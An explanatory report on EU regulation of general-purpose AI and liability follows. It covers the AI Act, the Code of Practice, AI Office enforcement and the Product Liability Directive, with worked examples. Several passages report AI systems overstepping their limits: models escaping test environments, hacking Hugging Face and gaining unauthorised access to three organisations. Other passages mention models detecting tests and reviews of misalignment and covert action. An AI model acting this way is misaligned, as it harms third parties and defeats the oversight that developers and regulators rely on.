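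The exception that Coglianese and Crum make for narrow tasks still applies when a single-task product runs on a general-purpose model. A regulator can therefore limit the CV tool's shortlisting gap whichever model it runs on. Setting a rule for the model's maker is harder, because its other customers may be using the model to write recipes or contracts.

The problem is worse for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude stocked drinks that employees wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, and a regulator who had tested it only there might well have approved it. But at the Wall Street Journal's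 headquarters, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

A regulator also cannot wait for results when a harm must not happen even once, as with an AI-assisted biological attack. It could instead ban models that give useful help with such an attack in a test, although advanced models can often detect tests.

Coglianese and Crum doubt that liability is enough on its own. It applies only after the harm, and firms have less reason to take precautions when they cannot predict how a court will judge them. The fault may lie with the model's maker, the source of its data, the company that adapted it or the user. Victims may also struggle to prove that the maker caused the harm or should have foreseen it. Coglianese and Crum would therefore keep liability as one part of the system but rely mainly on management-based rules backed by outside audits, as they would for AI in general. The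 audits matter because a company has more to lose than a regulator does from finding a danger in the company's model.

### Duties for every model, and more for the largest

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must:

- document how it built and tested the model, and give this file to the AI Office or a national authority on request
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
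- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses a systemic risk.

A vendor that builds its CV tool on another company's model can use this information to prepare its own documentation. But the model's maker may never have tested how the model ranks applicants, so the vendor must still test for bias itself.

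Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), systemic risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

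The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Engineers often estimate the number for a language model as follows:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of training text

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion pieces of text took about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, which is below the threshold. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same text took about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above it.

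Companies can work out this number before training ends, which makes the rule easy to apply. But it measures the computing used in training rather than the danger a model poses, and better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computing. The Commission can therefore designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its number of users, and the maker of a larger model can argue that it poses no such risk. An alert from the EU's panel of independent scientists, approved by a simple majority, can also lead to a designation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

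### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 does not specify how a company should evaluate a model or which risks it may accept. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, gives more detail. It is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the AI Office another adequate way of complying. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

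Makers of models with systemic risk that sign the safety chapter commit to producing three kinds of document.

| Document | When the company produces it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security framework | Before release, with a review at least once a year | When the company will test its models, which levels of risk it accepts, which safeguards each level requires, and when it expects to reach the next level |
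| Model report | By release, or up to 15 working days later if it sends an interim report | How the model works and behaves, test results, safeguards, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable |
| Serious incident report | Between 2 and 15 days after the company learns of the incident | What happened, who suffered harm, how the model was involved, the likely cause and the company's response |

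The deadline for an incident report is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harms.

The framework works partly like an outcome rule, because the company must define its risk levels in measurable terms and may not release a model whose risk it considers unacceptable. However, the company chooses the levels. The model report partly makes up for this, because the company must state in it the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. For example, if a company argues that a model is safe because the model cannot complete a cyberattack alone, a single test in which the model completes one refutes the argument.

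The Code also requires companies to decide who is responsible for these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this part, known as Commitment 8, which divides the work into four roles:

- **Oversight:** supervising how the company handles risk, usually through a board committee.
- **Ownership:** managing the risks of particular models, as a head of research might.
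- **Support and monitoring:** helping the risk owners and checking their work, as a chief risk officer might.
- **Assurance:** telling the board whether the whole arrangement works, as internal or outside auditors do.

The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Otherwise, safety testers may have to compete with product teams for chips. Separating the roles also helps an investigator find out whether a danger went unnoticed or a manager overruled someone who had noticed it.

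### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office can require a provider to supply information and documents. Under *Article 92* (European Commission), it can evaluate a model itself if that information is not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can then order the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit is €1.5 billion.

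The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. The Commission may demand all the access that the provider's own employees have, including access to the source code and the model's weights. National authorities investigating a CV tool have no explicit right to its weights. The Commission may also make the provider switch off any logging that could record the Commission's tests. This is a sensible precaution, because a company that knew the test questions could train its model to answer them well.

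If the danger is urgent, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

### The first cases

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

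The first dispute is about incidents during testing. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an error had connected the tests to the internet, although the instructions said the models were in a simulation.

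Anthropic found those three incidents by scanning about 141,000 records of its tests. In August, while collecting records for METR, it noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The fourth incident had gone unnoticed for seven months at a company that was looking for such incidents. A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident could not have led to its earlier discovery.

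OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

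The Commission may not have the power to punish either company for these incidents, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape from a test as putting an agent into service. A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market. The Commission compares such a model to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

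The comparison is a better argument that the law should cover escapes than that it already does. The Commission has a stronger argument under Article 55, which requires providers to address systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. That wording could apply to poor containment during tests of a model that the company later sold, but the argument is weaker if the company never released the model.

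The Office also has few people for this work. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that only 40 of its staff worked on AI safety. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

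### What a company's own risk report can prove

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of such a declaration. Part of it covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, that the misalignment it knows about should cause little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. It adds that its safeguards would probably prevent many of the catastrophes that could still occur.

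*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that argument for METR. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

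Their reason for thinking the risk low determines how long that judgment will last. In simplified form:

risk = chance of misalignment × chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe × chance that safeguards fail

Suppose the three chances are 20%, 0.1% and 50%, which makes the risk 0.01%. If a more capable model raises the second to 10%, the risk rises to 1%, even though the model is no more likely to be misaligned and the safeguards are no worse. These numbers are invented, but they show why a regulator should treat a finding of this kind as temporary and ask for new evidence whenever capabilities improve.

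The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing from the review. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a regulator relying on the published report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

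METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A company that sets a threshold and also decides whether its models have crossed it can easily settle doubtful cases in its own favor.

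Anthropic has since made such access more regular. On 15 October 2026 it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessors, and that it would have no veto over their published analysis. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, gives the details. In the November review, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing information.

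This is a clear improvement on a review that the company can block, but depends on Anthropic's consent. The AI Office can demand similar access by law, though it may struggle to find people to use it. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This rule protects independence but could count against the evaluators who know these companies best.

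### Models that never leave the company

At the July cutoff date for Anthropic's report, only the company's own staff could use its most capable model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that such models deserve attention because companies often run them with fewer safeguards and let them change code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Customers and outside researchers are also not there to notice when something goes wrong.

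It is unclear how far the AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Its duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, and a model used only in a Californian office may never be placed there. Kwon and Casper note that the Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, which can extend coverage to the models inside them. The preamble excludes some purely internal uses, but it also provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. This supports broad coverage, though a preamble cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain.

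The Code also leaves a gap in timing, because a company owes its detailed model report only when it places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper note that before then the AI Office must rely mainly on the company's general framework. The duty to report serious incidents, however, covers a model's whole life. Companies may also change internal models continuously, and they decide themselves which changes are large enough to require a new assessment.

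The AI Office can ask about a model only if it knows or suspects that the model exists. Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by keeping inspectors on site. California takes a lighter approach. Every three months, large developers must send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The AI Office could ask European and American companies for something similar, including a list of internal models above the threshold and what each can access. Employees can also report violations through the AI Office's whistleblower tool.

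It is practical for outsiders to assess companies' internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of their internal agents between February and March 2026, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But they volunteered, so a developer with something to hide could have declined.

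## Who pays when an AI system causes harm?

Fines under the AI Act punish a firm but do not compensate the people it harmed, who have to rely on liability law. Liability works like an outcome rule applied after the harm occurs, and the prospect of paying damages gives a firm a reason to take care.

### When a precaution pays

A firm that cares only about money takes a precaution if

cost of the precaution < expected damages it avoids

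Suppose a vendor sells an AI system that looks for tumours in lung scans. Extra testing would cost €300,000 a year and cut the number of patients the system injures from ten a year to four. If each injury costs the patient €100,000, the testing prevents €600,000 of harm a year. The vendor could also spend €1 million a year on security, which would halve a 1% yearly chance of a disaster costing €500 million.

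| Situation | Harm the precaution prevents (expected, per year) | Damages the vendor avoids | Cost | Does it pay the vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, and every injured patient wins compensation | €600,000 | €600,000 | €300,000 | Yes |
| Testing, but only four in ten do | €600,000 | €240,000 | €300,000 | No |
| Security, and the vendor could pay for the whole disaster | €2.5 million | €2.5 million | €1 million | Yes |
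| Security, but the vendor has only €50 million | €2.5 million | €250,000 | €1 million | No |

The second row is realistic because a patient rarely learns that software missed her tumour. A court could restore the incentive by multiplying each award by 2.5, but European courts generally award only what the victim lost. In the last row, the vendor goes bankrupt whether the disaster costs €50 million or €500 million, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference.

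A vendor's incentive to prevent harm also depends on what the victim must prove. Under a fault rule, the victim must prove the vendor was careless, so a court has to decide how much testing was enough for a model whose workings nobody can interpret. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to decide this, because the vendor pays even if it was careful. The vendor must then weigh the cost of testing against the harm, and it usually knows more about both than a judge does.

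### Software becomes a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (a May 2026 correction changed the date from 9 December). It defines software as a product. The preamble (*Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024) adds that this includes AI systems and software used over the internet, and that courts should treat an AI system's provider as its manufacturer.

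The manufacturer is liable even when it is not at fault, but only if the product is defective, meaning that it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A tumour detector that misses one cancer is not necessarily defective, since radiologists miss cancers too. But a manufacturer cannot make an unsafe product acceptable just by listing its dangers in the instructions.

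The Directive covers three kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- loss or corruption of data that the victim does not use for work

Compensation includes the resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost income, as well as pain and suffering where national law allows. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that the old €500 deductible for property damage disappears. But the Directive does not cover financial losses that occur without any of these kinds of damage. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) gives the example of AI agents that act for customers. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses the customer's money.

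A victim can often choose whom to sue. If the vendor built its detector on another company's model and that model caused the defect, both companies are liable for the full amount. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer. The vendor is still liable if a radiologist also made a mistake, and it cannot exclude its liability by contract. Non-commercial open-source software is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

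### Updates and learning

A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. That defence makes sense for a kettle that someone has damaged, but not for software that the vendor keeps changing. The Directive therefore removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates.

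The same principle applies to systems that learn in use. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If an update or continuous learning substantially changes a system, the law treats it as newly supplied at that moment. A detector sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a major update.

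Manufacturers are still not liable if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while they controlled the product. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, because a vendor might use it for a strange failure inside a neural network. It should not succeed if ordinary testing would have revealed the failure, because discovering a defect does not require explaining it.

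### Proof without an explanation

In principle, the victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If courts applied that rule strictly, almost no one harmed by an opaque model could meet it. The Directive therefore lets the victim obtain evidence and, in several situations, requires the court to presume what the victim cannot prove.

Once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The judge can limit who sees the documents to protect trade secrets. The judge can also require the manufacturer to present technical evidence in a form people can understand, which may mean compiling a new document.

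| What the victim shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose the evidence it had to | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | The defect caused the harm |
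| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption. The last row matters most for AI. The European Union names machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and gives the example of a victim who could prove the causal link only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". The victim does not have to explain which features of the system make her case hard to prove.

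Suppose the lung detector clears a patient's scan and a doctor finds a large tumour 14 months later. An independent radiologist says the tumour was visible on the first scan. This makes the patient's claim plausible, so the court orders the vendor to hand over its test results. The vendor promised in the instructions that the system finds 90% of tumours of that size, but the results show that it found only 70% after an update shortly before her scan.

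That shortfall is good evidence of a defect, and a late diagnosis is the kind of harm one would expect from it. The miss rates also support a causal link. Of every 100 such tumours, the old version missed 10 and the new one misses 30. If the new version misses every tumour the old one missed, the update is responsible for 20 of the 30, or 67%. If the new version missed only 15, the figure would be 33% and her case would be much weaker, although the Directive sets no percentage for "likely".

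The vendor could respond by running the old version on the patient's scan. If that version also missed the tumour, the update made no difference to her. Neither side has to explain how the network reads a scan, because the court can decide from the test results and the rerun. The patient may still lose if the system performed as promised and she was among the 10% of patients whose tumours it was expected to miss. She would then have to show that a 90% detection rate was not safe enough, or that the hospital was negligent.

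### When the records are missing

The AI Act's record-keeping duties can help her. The preamble says that a court should presume that a product is defective if it lacks the legally required means to log its operation. A vendor that leaves out the logs required by the AI Act could therefore have to prove, without logs as evidence, that its system was not defective. For AI in medical devices, the logging duty starts only on 2 August 2028.

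A system whose logs were deleted is a harder case than one that never kept any. The vendor has to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and the AI Act generally requires it to keep logs for only six months. The patient in the example has three years to sue, counted from when she knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and whom to sue. The vendor could lawfully have deleted the log of her scan before anyone found the tumour. The hospital may still have the log, but the Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. An honest vendor has a reason to keep logs longer, since they may prove that its system worked.

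### Late national laws

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass the national laws needed to put the directive into effect. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had done so, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and the law firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Januschewsky reports that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December.

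The delay matters because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. An Austrian patient would have to rely on the old law, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can, or seek compensation from the state for its delay.

National laws will also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not let manufacturers argue that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany mostly keeps that defence. Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", which would make it easier to win a claim against the maker of an opaque system. The Directive does not clearly permit that change, so courts may have to decide whether it is valid.

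### What the rejected applicant can claim

The applicant in 212th place cannot claim compensation under the Directive, even if the CV tool was badly defective. She lost the chance of a job, and the Directive's preamble says that discrimination, privacy infringements and purely financial losses should not by themselves trigger liability.

Her best claim is against the employer under EU equality law. She could argue indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. The tool deducted 16 points for her career break, and more women than men take such breaks. If she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none, or that the practice was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Equivalent rules cover age, disability, religion, sexual orientation and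 ethnic origin.

This shift in the burden of proof works against employers who do not understand their own tools. In the *Danfoss* case (1989), a Danish employer's pay system was so opaque that women could not tell why they earned less. The Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove the system did not discriminate if a woman showed that women earned less on average across a fairly large group. Likewise, an employer using the CV tool would have a poor defence if it could say only that the software found a pattern. It would need evidence that penalising career breaks improves its choices, such as a test showing that the tool predicts performance much less well without the penalty.

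The first step is still difficult because she needs facts about how the tool treats women, and her GDPR request will not show how many women reached the shortlist. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice ruled that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, although a court may hold it against the employer if it refuses to give any information. In Germany, she also has only two months from the rejection to make her claim, and the employer has at least one month to answer her data request.

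If she wins, she may not receive much. Without the break she would have scored 62, and the last person on the shortlist scored 64, so the employer could show that it would have rejected her anyway. German law limits compensation in such cases to three months' salary. The Court of Justice allowed countries to set this limit in *Draehmpaehl* (1997), provided that the employer bears the burden of proof.

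She could also claim compensation under the GDPR if the automatic rejection was unlawful, but she would have to show that it caused her actual damage.

These claims do little to deter unfair screening. In the earlier example, a CV tool used by 200 employers kept 500 older applicants off shortlists each month, or 6,000 a year. If one in a thousand sued and won €6,000, the employers would pay €36,000 a year in total, an average of €180 each. The vendor, whose model caused the problem, would pay nothing unless its contracts required it to. An equality body could bring a stronger case on behalf of many applicants where national law allows it.

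### The law that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI systems. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but the directive would have made it easier to prove a breach of duty and its influence on the system's output. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, even before the claimant sued, and presumed a breach of duty by anyone who refused. If the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent the harm, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, the court would generally have presumed that it did.

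The proposal would have helped the patient most against the hospital, which the Product Liability Directive does not usually cover. If the hospital had used the detector on a type of scan that the instructions ruled out, she would not have had to prove how this caused the network's error. The applicant could have sought the vendor's test results before deciding whether to sue, and might have had a claim against the vendor. But the proposal left national law to determine which losses qualify for compensation, so it would not have guaranteed her any.

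The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Commissioner Jozef Síkela emphasised different reasons in October 2026, telling the European Parliament that the Commission had supported the proposal but national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight, as reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026).

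Socialist and Green members want a new law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who helped lead Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules, but her reply does not address compensation. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, observes that fines can punish a company without giving victims anything.

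But van Sparrentak's comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the Product Liability Directive already covers injuries caused by AI, just as it covers those caused by a charger. It leaves gaps for other losses and other victims. Van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), says some members of Parliament worry that people and businesses are not fully protected from companies' experiments. The break-in at Hugging Face illustrates the problem, because the Directive compensates only individuals and does not make developers liable for products they have neither sold nor put into service.

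### Should liability go further?

Some supporters of strict liability would drop the requirement of a defect, so that whoever profits from a risky system pays for all the harm it causes. The European Parliament proposed something similar in 2020 for operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and a limit of €2 million for death or injury. Victims would then not have to argue about how safe a system should be.

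The main objection to making companies pay for the harm their AI systems cause is that they don't receive the full value of the benefits. Suppose an AI cancer detector finds 100 cancers that doctors would have missed, and misses ten that they would have found. A vendor that had to compensate those ten patients might withdraw a product that helps far more people than it hurts. Making vendors liable only for defective products reduces this risk, but may leave the ten patients with nothing. A compensation fund could help them without causing the vendor to withdraw the detector, and some member states already have such schemes for people harmed by medicines that were not defective.

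Critics also worry that a single claim could ruin a small developer. The Directive offers limited relief by letting a manufacturer agree not to recover damages from a small company that supplies software for its product. The injured person can still sue either of them.

Compulsory insurance addresses the problem of firms that cannot pay. In the disaster example, a vendor with €50 million would need cover for the full €500 million. The fair premium is 1% of that, or €5 million a year, before the insurer's costs. If better security halves the risk, the premium falls by €2.5 million, which makes the €1 million precaution worthwhile again. The vendor would then have nearly the same incentive to take precautions as a company that could cover the full loss from its own funds.

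Insurance gives a vendor a financial reason to improve its security only if the insurer can tell that the risk has fallen. If the insurer charges every vendor the same premium, a vendor saves nothing by improving. Insurers set car premiums using records of millions of past accidents, but they have no such records for a new kind of AI system. An insurer could instead ask for independent tests and incident records, and it would risk its own money if it accepted poor ones.

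A second difficulty is that AI losses can occur together. A faulty update to a detector can affect every hospital using it at once, whereas one driver's mistake does not make other drivers crash. Insurers would probably limit their cover, leaving the public or the victims to bear the remaining losses. Compulsory insurance is therefore easiest to justify for driverless cars and medical systems, where individual claims are modest and insurers already have relevant experience. No insurer could pay for the worst disasters feared from advanced AI, so liability cannot replace precautions against them.
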